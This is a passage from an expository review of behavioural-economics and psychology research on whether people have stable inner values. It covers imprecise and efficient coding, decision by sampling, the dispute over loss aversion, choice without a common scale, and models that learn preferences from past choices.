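The model also predicts that people who choose more erratically should be more cautious. This prediction helps test where the noise enters, which good fit alone would not settle. Risk aversion and inconsistency both depend on ν in this model, but they are separate traits if the noise comes late. The Columbia students whose choices were more random did tend to be more cautious. Khaw and colleagues report that a replication found the same, and that both traits were correlated with imprecision on a separate test of judging numbers. Those are correlations, and people who are bad with numbers may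 have other reasons to avoid gambles. But in another experiment they cite, people became more cautious when given a second mental task to do at the same time, which is harder to explain as a difference in taste.

### Spending precision where it is needed

In the account so far, the noise is the same at every point on the logarithmic scale. Efficient coding is the hypothesis that the noise adjusts to the amounts that are common in a person's surroundings. A brain that can distinguish only a limited number of levels uses them best if they are most closely spaced where most amounts fall. The same principle explains why someone who steps from a dark room into a bright one is briefly blinded, until her eyes adjust to the new range of brightness.

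Frydman and Jin (2020), in *Efficient Coding and Risky Choice*, use a model in which a fixed number of neurons, each either on or off, register an amount. The chance that any one of them is on is

θ(x) = sin²(πF(x) / 2)

where F(x) is the share of expected amounts that are smaller than x. The signal is the number of neurons that are on. Suppose there are ten, and prizes are spread evenly between $16 and $24. A prize of $18 then switches on 1.5 neurons on average and a prize of $22 switches on 8.5, so she will rarely confuse them. If prizes are spread between $8 and $32 instead, the same two prizes switch on 3.7 and 6.3, and she will confuse them much more often.

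Weber's law is a special case under this hypothesis. People should distinguish small amounts best if those are the most common, but the pattern should reverse if large amounts are more common.

Frydman and Jin had 150 students choose between a sure amount and an even chance of a larger prize or nothing. In a narrow block of 300 choices, prizes ranged from $16 to $24 and sure amounts from $8 to $12. In a wide block, prizes ranged from $8 to $32 and sure amounts from $4 to $16. The average prize and average sure amount were the same in both blocks, and 30 of the choices appeared in both. Each extra dollar in the sure amount made students 18.6 percentage points more likely to take it in the narrow block, compared with 13.7 points in the wide one. Students also made the shared choices faster in the narrow block, taking 1.97 seconds compared with 2.20.

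These figures compare students on their first block. The range changed halfway through, and students who moved from the narrow range to the wide one became less sensitive to the amounts. Practice can't explain this, since they were seeing the shared choices for the second time and still became less sensitive. The effect was weaker among those who moved from wide to narrow, and for prizes it was no longer statistically significant. Frydman and Jin suggest that people notice when unfamiliar large and small amounts start to appear, but not when they stop.

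The same students then did a task without gambles, judging whether numbers were above or below 65. On numbers between 56 and 74, they were right 95.0% of the time when all the numbers came from that range, and 92.3% when the numbers ran from 31 to 99. Every student knows that 62 is less than 65, so this result supports the claim that people use a rough sense of size even with written digits. The estimated precision of students' coding in this task correlated with their precision in the gambling task at 0.30, which is modest but suggests that the two have a common source.

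A second experiment kept the range of prizes at $8 to $32 but varied which prizes were common. In the 2020 draft, 40 students were 5.4 percentage points more likely to gamble on the same ten problems when large prizes had been common than when small ones had. In the version published in 2022, Frydman and Jin also report that people took more risk as large payoffs became more frequent, and link this to people perceiving the gamble's larger payoff more accurately. In *On the Source and Instability of Probability Weighting* (2023), they extended the idea from amounts to probabilities, and again found that people responded more to the probabilities they saw often.

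The offers someone saw a few minutes ago don't change what $10 will buy. If they affect whether she chooses $10 or a gamble, her choices are not stable in the sense that matters here, even if her underlying wish for money never changes.

### Valuing food

An experimenter can compare a person's estimate of a sum of money with the true amount, but nobody can check the true value of a packet of crisps to the person who might eat it. Rafael Polanía, Michael Woodford and Christian Ruff (2019) tried to get round this by having people rate the same foods twice. In their first experiment, 38 people in Switzerland rated how much they wanted to eat each of 64 supermarket products, and then unexpectedly had to rate them all again. Afterwards they chose between pairs of the products.

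People chose less consistently between two foods when their ratings of those foods had varied more, even after accounting for the difference between the average ratings. A second experiment, with 37 people and a numbered scale, gave the same result. The researchers then used each person's ratings to estimate a value for every food and the distribution of values that person was used to, and predicted their choices from these estimates. The efficient-coding model predicted the choices better than the other models they tried.

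In these experiments, the estimated distributions leaned towards foods people liked. Efficient coding therefore implies that people should distinguish more finely among foods they like than among foods they dislike, whereas Weber's law would suggest the opposite. In a further experiment with 28 people, ratings of well-liked foods did vary less between occasions, and people were more confident in them.

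In a test for biases in the ratings, 24 people saw each food for 0.9 seconds on one occasion and 2.6 seconds on the other. If haste only added noise at a late stage, the short viewings should have made the ratings more scattered without changing their averages. But the averages changed. After a short viewing, people rated foods close to the most common value further from it, and foods far from that value closer to it.

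The model predicts both shifts. For foods far from the common values, the prior pulls the estimate towards those values, as it did with the $40. Near the common values, a second effect is stronger. Coding gets coarser with distance from them, so an imprecise signal could have come from a wider range of values on the outer side than on the inner side, and the best guess moves outwards.

Late noise is unlikely to produce this pattern by chance. But the researchers had to use ratings made after long viewings as their standard, and these are estimates too. The fixed values in the model may also be only as-if quantities.

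### Values that move during the session

If people decode a fixed value with fresh noise each time they choose, their errors should be independent. In *Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making*, Zylberberg, Bakkour and colleagues found that errors in snack choices are related. They reanalysed data from 30 people who had each stated how much they would pay, up to $3, for each of 60 snacks. Each person then chose between two snacks 210 times, seeing each snack seven times. People chose the snack they had priced higher only 64% of the time.

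For 26 of the 30 participants, values inferred from their other choices predicted a given choice better than their stated prices did. Some pairs of snacks came up twice, and people were more likely to choose the same snack both times if the two occasions were close together. If each snack had a fixed value and the noise in each choice were independent, the time between the two occasions would make no difference.

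Zylberberg and colleagues tried a simple rule in which each choice raises the value of the chosen snack and lowers the value of the rejected one by the same amount. The best-fitting amount averaged $0.18. A snack that someone chose all seven times would therefore gain $1.26, which is a lot on a $3 scale. The updated values also predicted how long people took to decide, although the researchers had not used decision times to calculate them.

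The rule's success alone doesn't show that values change, because the rule could also succeed if the stated prices were careless reports of fixed values. Choices would then reveal the errors, and updating after each choice would gradually correct them. The repeated pairs are better evidence that values change, because correcting a bad starting price wouldn't make a person's choices between the same two snacks diverge over time. Zylberberg and colleagues suggest that people construct a snack's value while they deliberate, and that what comes to mind affects their next few choices. For example, seeing chips may make someone notice that she wants something salty, which then influences what she picks next.

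The change may come from a growing craving for salt, in which case it is like hunger and doesn't count against stability. But the data also allow that merely picking a snack makes it more attractive, which would count against stability. Either way, random error around a fixed value isn't enough for the imprecise-coding view. The value people are estimating must also change, or their errors must persist from one choice to the next.

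### Where the imprecision arises

The models of Khaw and colleagues and of Frydman and Jin assume that people encode each amount separately, form an estimate for each option, and only then compare the options. A later experiment by Giulia Mezzadri and Woodford, reported in *Sources of imprecision in integrated value comparisons* (2026), is evidence against this order. They showed 112 people seven pairs of numbers in quick succession, with one number on the left and one on the right. Participants then had to say which side had the higher average, and earned more for better answers. The correct answer didn't depend on participants' tastes, so their errors can't be explained as preferences.

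The researchers changed only how the numbers were paired. Suppose the left side has 15, 45 and 75, and the right side has 17, 44 and 78. The right side's total is higher by 4. The numbers can appear as 15 with 17, 45 with 44 and 75 with 78, or as 15 with 44, 45 with 78 and 75 with 17. Someone who keeps a separate running impression of each side should do equally well with either arrangement, however noisy her impressions are.

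Participants were right 74% of the time when each number appeared with one of similar size. With the other pairings they were right 52 to 53% of the time, barely better than guessing. The difference appeared whether each pair stayed on screen for half a second or nearly a second, and whether participants chose which side to keep or which to discard.

So people must have been comparing the two numbers in each pair and adding up the differences. Mezzadri and Woodford found that models with two sources of error fitted most participants. Larger differences were noisier, and people also gave them too much or too little weight. At one extreme, some participants seemed to do little more than count which side had the larger number in more pairs.

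These results rule out a class of models for this task, including those in which people distort each number before adding it up. They apply less clearly to the shopper. The numbers appeared in quick succession in side-by-side pairs, which encourages comparison within each pair, whereas she may be looking at only one bottle. The test is worth repeating with goods whose features appear in different pairings.

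Most participants also did more than count wins, keeping a running total of how far one side was ahead. That total is a magnitude, but it describes the pair rather than either option. This puts these participants in the middle family of Vlaev and colleagues' classification, where people use scales but never value an option as a whole.

### Telling an estimate from a comparison

Supporters of imprecise coding agree with those who doubt inner values that the shopper carries no exact figure for the Rioja, that she produces her estimate afresh when she needs it, and that irrelevant wines and prices can affect it. But they maintain that she uses an estimate of how good the wine is to choose, which is an inner value even though it isn't stable.

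Frydman and Jin's theory is close to theories in which people judge an amount by its rank among others. In their formula, an amount affects the neurons only through F(x), its rank among the amounts the person expects. They acknowledge that decision by sampling, one of the rank theories, makes similar predictions, and they count both of their gambling experiments as evidence for its core mechanism. Changing the range or frequency of past payoffs is therefore a poor way to tell the two views apart.

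Tests under time pressure may distinguish the two explanations better. Polanía and his colleagues argue that if people judged a food by comparing it with a few remembered ones, they would recall fewer when hurried, so their ratings would become more erratic but stay the same on average. The average ratings in their study shifted, which favours decoding unless haste also changes which foods come to mind.

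Another test would keep an amount's rank fixed and change the distances. One group would first see prizes of $5, $10 and $30, and another would see $5, $18 and $30. A new prize of $20 is larger than two of the three in both groups, so people who judge it only by how many recent prizes it beats should treat it the same way in both. People who decode an amount in dollars should not, because the second group's expectations centre on a higher figure. With β at 0.8 and expectations centred on the geometric mean of the three prizes, they would perceive the $20 as about $17.90 in the first group and $18.60 in the second. The sure amounts would need their own unchanging background, or the shift would affect both sides of the choice and cancel out. A difference of 70 cents is small compared with the noise in single choices, so the experiment would need many of them.

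## The view that people compare without computing value

On the two views described so far, the shopper has some sense of how good the Rioja is, even if it is only a rough estimate. Nick Chater thinks she can manage without one. In his interview with Singh, he gave three reasons for this opinion:

- People are very bad at judging how bright, loud or heavy something is, but good at telling which of two things is brighter, louder or heavier.
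- If the brain could put a stable value on a piece of chocolate or a television programme, value would be an odd exception to this pattern.
- People don't need such values, because they can choose by comparing options directly.

### The argument from loudness

The psychologist Wendell Garner did some of the best-known work on absolute judgement in the 1950s. When people hear tones one at a time and have to identify each one, they can reliably tell apart only about five levels of loudness, compared with 100 or so when they hear tones in pairs. In another experiment, Garner played listeners a 90-decibel tone and asked whether other tones were more or less than half as loud. Listeners who heard tones of 55 to 65 decibels put the halfway point at about 60, those who heard 65 to 75 put it at about 70, and those who heard 75 to 85 put it at about 80. Each group chose the middle of the range it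 heard, although an 80-decibel sound has a hundred times the power of a 60-decibel one.

Vlaev and colleagues give similar examples from other senses. A dull grey patch looks white if nothing in view is brighter. A sugar solution tastes sweeter when most of the others are weak, and the concentration people find most pleasant is then lower. The finding about pleasantness matters most here, because pleasantness is closer to value than sweetness is.

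People judge absolute magnitudes badly, but they can still distinguish five levels, and a shopper who could sort wines into five grades would have a coarse inner value for each. Garner's listeners may also have had no good way to answer his question. A shopper can choose between two wines without knowing whether one is half as good as the other, although she does need something like that knowledge to choose between gambles.

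Chater argues by analogy from loudness to value, but the analogy supports a weaker conclusion than he wants. Loudness depends on context, but people do hear it. If value is like loudness, people should have a sense of value that shifts with context, as the imprecise-coding view already proposes. Chater accepts that some brain signals correlate with value, but thinks they vary too much to be useful. For example, average chocolate disappoints someone who expected very good chocolate and delights someone who expected something dull.

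Chater describes a buyer who compares two cars directly and chooses the one that is better on three points and worse on one, because three is more than one. She might instead decide that the one point is important enough to settle the matter. If she has to weigh how much each advantage matters to decide between these approaches, she seems to need a scale of value. Defenders of this view therefore need a rule that produces sensible trade-offs from judgements of "more" and "less" alone.

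### Decision by sampling

Stewart, Chater and Brown (2006), in *Decision by sampling*, propose such a rule. They assume that people can call examples to mind, tell which of two is larger, and keep count. To judge an amount of money, a person samples some other amounts, partly from the choice in front of her and partly from memory, and counts how many of them it beats:

subjective value of x = (number of sampled amounts that x beats) / (number of amounts sampled)

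Suppose she has in mind $1, $2, $3, $5, $8, $20, $50 and $100. An offer of $10 is more than five of the eight, so its subjective value is 0.625. An offer of $60 is more than seven, which gives 0.875. The first $10 adds 0.625, and the next $50 adds only 0.25. An economist watching her choices would conclude that her utility for money flattens as the amounts grow, but the flattening comes entirely from the amounts she remembers, most of which are small. If she had $5, $20, $30, $40, $50, $55, $80 and $100 in mind instead, the first $10 would add 0.125 and the next $50 would add 0.625.

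She is unlikely to recall all eight amounts every time. If she draws five at random from the original list, allowing repeats, $10 beats about three of them on average, but two or fewer 28% of the time. Her judgements will vary even if she makes no mistakes, so the theory explains some of the noise that defenders of stable values have to assume.

On this view, people choose between options by keeping a tally for each. They add one to an option's tally whenever one of its features wins a comparison, and they take the first option whose tally reaches a threshold. They can compare prizes with other prizes and probabilities with other probabilities, without having to convert one into the other.

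### Losses, delays and probabilities

The theory's predictions depend on what people remember. Stewart, Chater and Brown look for records of what people come across, and assume that memory roughly matches it.

They used a year of payments into accounts at a large British bank to rank gains, and payments out to rank losses. Small payments in were much more common than large ones, so a gain of £1,000 ranks less than twice as high as one of £500. People tend to receive their salary in one lump and spend it in many small amounts, so small payments make up an even larger share of payments out. A loss of £50 therefore ranks higher among losses than a gain of £50 among gains. This would explain loss aversion, the tendency for losses to weigh more heavily than equal gains.

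Stewart, Chater and Brown counted web pages that mentioned delays of up to a year, such as "a day" or "24 hours", and found that short delays were mentioned far more often. If people judge a wait against the delays they remember, extending it from one day to two therefore makes it longer than many more of them, while extending it from 10 days to 11 makes little difference. This fits a well-known inconsistency, in which someone prefers $100 tomorrow to $110 the day after, but would rather have $110 in 11 days than $100 in 10. To explain why people are more patient about large sums than small ones, Stewart, Chater and Brown also have to assume that large sums remind people of long delays, which make a given wait seem short by comparison.

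People usually describe probabilities in words, so the researchers asked forty people to translate 71 phrases, such as "highly unlikely", into numbers by imagining how many of 100 balls in an urn were red. They then counted how often each phrase expressed a probability in a 100-million-word collection of British English. Phrases at the extremes, such as "never", were much more common than those in the middle. A probability's rank therefore rises quickly near 0% and near 100% and slowly in between, so people should give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones. Researchers often describe this pattern with a curve whose shape depends on a single number. That number was 0.59 when estimated from the phrases, close to the 0.61 that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had estimated from people's choices between gambles.

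This is an achievement, because prospect theory and its relatives assume these shapes without explaining them. But the shapes were already known when Stewart, Chater and Brown looked for records that might produce them, and web pages are at best a rough guide to the delays people remember. The theory is also hard to test, because nobody can observe which examples a person calls to mind. For example, people's ratings of a price often depend on how far it is from the cheapest and most expensive ones shown, as well as on its rank. Stewart, Chater and Brown attribute this to prices people remember from elsewhere. Experiments that control what people have just seen offer a better test.

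### Changing the amounts people see

*On the Origin of Utility, Weighting, and Discounting Functions* (Stewart, Reimers and Harris, 2015) describes an early test by Stewart. People chose between a 30% chance of 100 points and a 40% chance of 75 points. Some had just seen amounts spread from 25 to 150 points and probabilities bunched between 30% and 40%. Among these values, 100 points ranks only one place above 75, but 30% and 40% are at opposite ends of the range, and people preferred the 40% chance. Others, who had seen amounts bunched between 75 and 100 points and probabilities spread from 10% to 60%, preferred the 30% chance of 100 points.

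In another study, shoppers leaving a supermarket chose between a small chance of £1.50 and a larger chance of 50p. Those whose purchases had mostly cost between 50p and £1.50 tended to choose the £1.50, as if those purchases had made the two prizes seem further apart. The shoppers had chosen their own groceries, so the groups may have differed in other ways. A related experiment asked people to plan for their birthday before they chose between delayed payments. One attempt to replicate it failed, although a different study using birthdays succeeded.

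Stewart, Reimers and Harris then tried to change the shape of the utility curve. They had 41 students make 150 choices between a smaller chance of a larger sum and a larger chance of a smaller sum. One group saw the amounts £10, £20, £50, £100, £200 and £500. The other saw the mirror image, £10, £310, £410, £460, £490 and £500. The researchers estimated the utility of every amount from each group's choices, setting £500 at 1.

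The utility curve flattened for students who saw mostly small amounts and steepened for those who saw mostly large ones. £200 had a higher utility among students who saw mostly small amounts than £310 had among the others. The effect was as large in the first half of the session as in the second, so little exposure was needed. Further experiments changed the probabilities or delays on offer, and the corresponding curves mostly shifted as predicted. Overall, the choice of questions mattered about as much as the differences between people.

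Stewart, Reimers and Harris suspect that the textbook curves partly reflect which questions researchers usually ask. In a classic study of gambling, most of the amounts were small and most of the probabilities were near 0 or 1. Researchers expect the curves to be steep in those ranges, and according to the rank theory, asking more questions there makes the curves steep.

Alempaki, Canic and colleagues (2019), including Stewart, offered a new interpretation of these results in *Re-examining how utility and weighting functions get their shapes*, which they called a "quasi-adversarial collaboration". There is good reason to want one, because the two groups of students answered different questions. If the formula used to estimate utilities even slightly misdescribes how people choose, the size and direction of its error can depend on the questions, so people with identical tastes could produce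 different curves. Stewart's earlier test avoids this problem because both groups faced the same choice at the end.

### The dispute over loss aversion

The same problem led to an unresolved argument over loss aversion. To measure it, researchers often ask people to accept or reject a series of coin tosses, such as one that wins $20 or loses $10. From the answers, they estimate how much more a dollar lost counts than a dollar won. This ratio is called λ (lambda), and a λ of 2 means that losses count twice as much as gains.

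An earlier study had found a λ of 1.93 using gains of up to $40 and losses of up to $20. Walasek and Stewart (2014), in *How to Make Loss Aversion Disappear and Reverse*, noticed that a $20 gain and a $10 loss are each about halfway up those ranges. People who judge by rank should treat the two as equal, which would give a λ of 2 even if they had no special dislike of losses.

Walasek and Stewart gave 358 people online different ranges of gains and losses. When gains went up to $40 and losses to $20, the median λ was 1.79. When both ranges were the same, it was 1.00 or 1.02, so loss aversion had disappeared. When gains went up to $20 and losses to $40, it was 0.88, so gains counted for more than losses. A repeat of the experiment and a laboratory version with real money gave much the same results, except that λ in the laboratory was 1.23 when the ranges were equal. In the reversals, λ always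 stayed above the 0.5 that rank alone would predict. When losses went up to $60 and gains to $20, the reversal vanished and λ was 1.01.

Quentin André and Bart De Langhe objected in *No Evidence for Loss Aversion Disappearance and Reversal in Walasek and Stewart* (2021) that each group had judged different gambles. Suppose, for example, that someone gives gains and losses equal weight but becomes less sensitive to both as they grow, so that x dollars count as x^0.8. A straight line fitted to her gains up to $40 will be shallower than one fitted to her losses up to $20, and her estimated λ will be about 1.15. Swapping the ranges gives an estimate of about 0.87. André and De Langhe produced disappearing and reversing loss aversion in simulations of three models that did not involve rank. When they estimated λ only from gambles that every group had seen, it no longer differed between the groups.

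Walasek, Mullett and Stewart conceded in *Acceptance of mixed gambles is sensitive to the range of gains* (2021) that comparing λ across different gambles had been a mistake. But they pointed out that the groups differed greatly in how often they accepted the gambles they shared. In the group with gains up to $40 and losses up to $20, for example, a coin toss to win or lose $16 has a gain larger than only one of the eight gains but a loss larger than five of the eight losses, so people who judge by rank should reject it. With the ranges swapped, they should accept it. Acceptance rates on the shared gambles differed in this way.

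They also argued that λ is nearly useless as a measure of a person. When they randomly split a large set of choices between gambles and estimated each person's λ from both halves, people's rankings in one half were unrelated to their rankings in the other. If so, we can learn little from finding no difference in λ on a handful of shared gambles, and all four groups in the original experiment shared only nine.

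The acceptance rates are better evidence because they concern identical gambles, and they are hard to reconcile with a fixed value for each gain and loss. But they don't show that people judge by rank or choose without computing values. Someone who valued each gamble as a whole and accepted those better than most of the others would behave the same way. An even bet for $16 looks poor when most of the gambles are favourable and good when most are unfavourable. In a rejoinder, André and De Langhe (2021) urged researchers to look for data that only the theory being tested predicts, and these data don't meet that standard. André and De Langhe also found that rejections of the shared gambles rose with the stakes at the same rate in every group. This suggests that the ranges changed people's general willingness to gamble, not the weight they gave to losses.

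Later measurements suggest that some loss aversion remains whatever the stakes. *Prospect theory's loss aversion is robust to stake size* reports loss-aversion coefficients of 1.25 to 1.45 for both small and large amounts. This could reflect a stable trait, but it could also arise if people judge amounts by rank and bring memories of many small everyday losses to the laboratory.

### Choosing by rules and reasons

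The priority heuristic, like decision by sampling, is a theory of choice without values. In it, a person choosing between two gambles compares one feature at a time and stops as soon as she finds a large enough difference. She starts with the worst outcome of each gamble. If these differ by at least a tenth of the largest prize, she takes the gamble with the better one. If not, she compares the chances of the worst outcomes, and if these differ by at least 10 percentage points, she takes the gamble with the lower chance. Otherwise, she takes the gamble with the larger top prize.

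This rule reproduces the switch that expected utility theory forbids. When she chooses between $8 for sure and an 80% chance of $10, the worst outcomes are $8 and nothing, so she takes the $8. When she chooses between a 25% chance of $8 and a 20% chance of $10, the worst outcome is nothing in both cases. The chances of getting nothing are 75% and 80%, too close for the difference to count, so she takes the chance of $10.

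The psychologist Michael Birnbaum objected that people do not consider features in isolation like this. Suppose one gamble pays $95 or $5, another pays $55 or $20, and both have the same chance of paying the larger amount. The worst outcomes differ by $15, which is more than a tenth of $95, so someone using the priority heuristic always chooses the gamble with the $20 minimum. This holds even if the chance of the larger amount is 99%, when few people would give up $95 for $55. In Birnbaum's experiments, the importance of one feature depended on the others, and small differences on several features could together outweigh a larger difference on another. He also found few of the circular preferences that rules of this kind can produce. These results are strong evidence against the priority heuristic, but weaker evidence against decision by sampling, in which every feature can add to an option's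 tally.

Query theory traces the endowment effect to the reasons that come to mind. The owner of a mug first asks herself why she should keep it and then why she might prefer the money, while a person without a mug asks these questions in the opposite order. Answering the first question makes it harder to think of answers to the second, so the two people end up with different reasons, and the owner names a higher price. When Eric Johnson and his colleagues had people consider the questions in a different order, the gap in prices could disappear. This is good evidence that people put together a price when they need one, but weaker evidence that they do so without computing a value, because someone could also use her reasons to estimate how good the mug is.

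### Values with no common scale

These theories describe how people could choose without a common scale of value. Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, argue that no such scale exists, so people have to choose without one.

In Walasek and Brown's main example, a university is choosing between two job candidates. One has a citation score of 62 and a teaching rating of 4 out of 10. The other has a citation score of 40 and a teaching rating of 7. The choice is easy if only research matters, or only teaching. Walasek and Brown call research and teaching "covering values", the philosopher Ruth Chang's term for the respects in which people compare things. People can make trade-offs within a covering value. For example, a candidate's outgoing personality might make up for some disorganisation in the classroom. But Walasek and Brown deny that there is any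 higher scale, such as "academic quality", on which 22 points of citations could be weighed against three points of teaching.

If they are right, knowing how much better one candidate is at research is of little use, because nobody can weigh that amount against teaching. A chooser can then use only the order of the candidates on each covering value. Walasek and Brown think this is why people so often rely on ranks.

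Ranks lead to trouble, however. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow studied how a society might combine its members' rankings into one. He proved that with three or more options, no method can always produce a complete and transitive ranking while meeting a few reasonable conditions. If everyone prefers one option to another, society should too. Its ranking of two options shouldn't depend on a third. And no single person should always get their way. Walasek and Brown apply the theorem to a single mind, with covering values in place of voters. They illustrate it with three flats, ranked here from 1 (best) to 3 (worst):

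| | Flat A | Flat B | Flat C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Rent | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Size | 2 | 3 | 1 |

Suppose flat A beats flat B on location and size, B beats flat C on location and rent, and C beats A on rent and size. Someone who compares two flats at a time and picks the one that wins on more features will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A.

Removing an irrelevant option can also change the result. In a second example with seven features, one flat comes first on three and two others come first on two each, so the flat with three wins looks best. But if one of the others is withdrawn, the remaining rival beats that flat on four features. Someone choosing this way would violate independence of irrelevant alternatives without making a mistake or changing her mind about any feature.

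This is an elegant explanation of inconsistency, but Arrow's theorem shows only that inconsistencies are possible, not how often they occur. A person can also avoid them by letting one criterion decide everything, such as always taking the cheapest flat, although it would be objectionable for a society to give one voter that power.

The more basic question is whether people lack a common scale. The psychologist Jonathan Baron gives the example of a pregnant woman with a dangerous brain infection, whose treatment would raise her risk of miscarriage by one in 100,000. She would accept it without hesitation, which suggests that she can weigh one danger against the other. Walasek and Brown answer that simple rules can also produce orderly choices. She might, for instance, ignore any risk that small. But she would hesitate at some higher risk, perhaps one in 100 or one in three. If the risk she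 would accept rose steadily with the danger of the infection, it would be hard to defend the view that she follows a rule that never trades one off against the other.

Walasek and Brown exclude choices between gambles from their argument because they consider them unlike everyday decisions. This weakens the link between their argument and the evidence for decision by sampling, much of which comes from gambles for money. Only money is at stake in those experiments, so people have a common scale, and the lack of one can't explain any use of ranks. If people do use ranks there, it must be for another reason, and Walasek and Brown suggest efficient coding.

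## The view that magnitudes are labels learned from past choices

In decision by sampling, people remember amounts, but *Rational inference of relative preferences* (Srivastava and Schrater, 2012) models a chooser who remembers only which option was best in each kind of situation. She may recall that the Rioja was the best bottle at the supermarket and the Chianti the best at the Italian restaurant, but she doesn't remember how good either wine was.

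A person who saw gambles only as names would have no reason to treat a choice between a sure $1 and a 10% chance of $20 differently from a choice between a sure $1 and a 10% chance of $20,000. Srivastava and colleagues pointed out this problem in 2014 and called it "clearly unsatisfactory". Amounts evidently carry information about what to do. A person might use that information by turning $20,000 into an inner quantity. Or she might treat the number as an external label and have learned what to do when she sees it, much as drivers learn to stop at a red light without feeling that red is larger than green.

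### A record of what was best

Srivastava and Schrater call the kinds of situation "latent contexts", because the chooser has to infer which one she is in from the options she sees. They define an option's desirability as the probability that it is the one to pick:

D(x) = Σ p(r|x,c) p(x|c) p(c|o) / Σ p(x|c) p(c|o)

Both sums run over all the contexts she remembers. The terms are:

- p(c|o), the probability that she is in context c, given the options o in front of her
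- p(x|c), how often option x is available in that context
- p(r|x,c), how often x was the preferred option there

An option's desirability is a weighted average of its past success rates in different contexts. A context gets more weight if the person choosing is probably in it now and if it usually offers the option.

Suppose someone preferred the steak on 80% of her visits to good restaurants and 20% of her visits to cheap ones, and both kinds always serve it. If the menu makes her 70% sure that she is in a good restaurant, the desirability of steak is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62. If she is only 30% sure, it is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.38. If only half of good restaurants serve steak, its desirability when she is 70% sure falls from 0.62 to 0.34 / 0.65, or about 0.52, because a larger share of her experience with steak then comes from cheap places.

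Srivastava and Schrater apply this to a thought experiment by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa. A diner orders salmon when the menu offers salmon or steak, but switches to steak when he hears that the restaurant also has frog legs. In the model, frog legs are evidence that the restaurant is good. If he preferred salmon 70% of the time in cheap restaurants and steak 70% of the time in good ones, he should switch once he thinks the restaurant is more likely to be good than cheap.

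Srivastava and Schrater conclude that no utility function can explain the switch, which is true if the function gives each dish a single number. But the diner's tastes may be perfectly stable, because he learns something about the cook from seeing frog legs on the menu, as the visitor learned something about the host from being offered cocaine. A utility function can also depend on the context, for example by giving steak a 3 on the short menu and a 7 on the long one. Srivastava and Schrater are therefore mistaken when they reject this option on the grounds that no such function can exist.

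### From the best option to an acceptable one

The 2012 model needs feedback on which option was best. In Srivastava and Schrater's *Learning What to Want* (2015), the chooser needs to remember only whether an option was acceptable in a given context. She may have taken it because it was the nearest or because a friend asked her to. When she faces a new choice, she is more likely to recall contexts whose options overlap with the present ones.

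A habit that began by accident can therefore become a preference. This view doesn't explain the first choices, which Srivastava and Schrater mostly leave to other processes. They note that even an infant knows an injection is unpleasant, and that people learn what else is acceptable from their parents and later from others.

They cite an experiment by Egan and colleagues as support. The experimenters offered children stickers, and capuchin monkeys M&M's, until they found three colours that each child or monkey seemed to like equally. After choosing green over red, for example, the children and monkeys tended to choose blue over red. In the model, this is because red has already been rejected once and blue hasn't. However, fixed preferences can produce the same result if the children and monkeys didn't like the three colours exactly equally. Someone who ranks green above red must have one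 of three orders: green-blue-red, blue-green-red or green-red-blue. Blue ranks above red in two of them, so we should expect blue to be chosen about two times in three even if choosing doesn't change preferences.

Gambling tasks with repeated feedback offer more support. Srivastava and Schrater cite studies in which people consistently preferred options that won more often to options that paid more on average. Someone who keeps a tally of wins and losses would do this. Someone who felt a large loss only slightly more than a small one might do the same, so the studies don't show that people remember only the tally.

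Srivastava and Schrater list several limits of their theory. It can't explain choices that depend on misjudged probabilities or on delays. It also implies that someone choosing a route to work for the 2,000th time consults all 1,999 earlier trips, which would make familiar choices harder than new ones. Srivastava and Schrater suggest that people recall only a few past choices, but they don't specify which ones.

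### When the record looks like a ranking

A person with no values can still behave as if she had them. In 2012, Srivastava and Schrater gave three conditions under which desirability puts options in the same order as a fixed ordinal utility:

- She ranks any two options the same way in every context that contains both.
- Her rankings never run in a circle, even when they come from different contexts.
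- For any two options, she has seen the first without the second in as many contexts as the second without the first.

The first two conditions are close to what economists already assume. The third is new, and in the 2012 version it has to hold only in the long run, as her experience grows without limit. Srivastava and Schrater observe in the 2015 paper that it holds automatically when every option is always available, as textbook models assume, and in experiments where people see every option equally often. Economists may therefore find stable preferences partly because they study cases where the third condition holds. Where exposure is unequal, for example among poor people who rarely come across luxury goods, the theory predicts that preferences will depart from a fixed ranking.

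As stated, though, the third condition is too weak. Suppose a shopper ranks four wines in the order Barolo, Rioja, Chianti, Merlot, and has chosen once from each of these pairs:

| Pair on offer | Her choice |
|---|---|
| Rioja and Chianti | Rioja |
| Rioja and Barolo | Barolo |
| Chianti and Merlot | Chianti |
| Barolo and Merlot | Barolo |

Her choices are consistent, and all three conditions hold. Yet if she gives the four pairs equal weight, Rioja and Chianti tie, because she chose each once and rejected each once. Chianti ties only because it was paired with a less preferred wine than Rioja was. If she had seen all six possible pairs, she would have chosen Rioja in two of its three comparisons and Chianti in only one. The 2015 version can also break the tie, because it gives more weight to the pair that matches the present choice. So the match with ordinal utility depends on which options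 each one has been compared with, as well as on how many.

### How an amount can guide a choice

None of this helps with the two gambles, because an ordinal ranking learned from past choices covers only options she has met before. In the 2015 paper, Srivastava and Schrater explain why they think a label can help. They accept the evidence that people have no stable inner representation of value. But people are much more likely to choose an option that pays $20,000 on average than one that pays $2, so they conclude that external magnitude labels must convey information about what to do.

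Their first premise rests on studies in which the price people pay to avoid a pain, or their enjoyment of a wine, shifted with the surroundings. Even if we grant it, people might form a rough and shifting sense of how much $20,000 is, as the imprecise-coding view proposes. *The (Relative and Absolute) Subjective Value of Money* takes a position of this kind. It argues that people find money hard to evaluate because its value is abstract and its range almost unlimited, so they judge a sum on a small scale made up of whatever comparisons come to mind at the time.

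The label view is more plausible for money than for most things, because people have to learn from others which banknotes are worth more.

### From berries to banknotes

Srivastava and colleagues introduced labels by adding a term m to the desirability formula:

D(x) = Σ p(r|x,m,c) p(x|m) p(m|c) p(c) / Σ p(x|m) p(m|c) p(c)

The sums now run over labels as well as contexts. The new terms are p(m|c), how common label m is in context c, and p(x|m), how often option x occurs with label m.

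They illustrate it with a forager who has to choose between berry bushes on a hill, in a forest and in a valley. The label is the amount of red he can see on a bush. He knows how much red is typical of each place, which bushes go with a given amount of red, and which ones he chose before. He also lives near the hill, so most of his experience comes from there. So he prefers a sparse bush on the hill to a dense one in the forest, without estimating how good the berries will be.

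An economist would explain the same choice by the longer walk to the forest. The forager also has to sense how much red there is on each bush, even if he never turns that magnitude into a value. Numerals are a better case for the theory, because people can read them without sensing any quantity.

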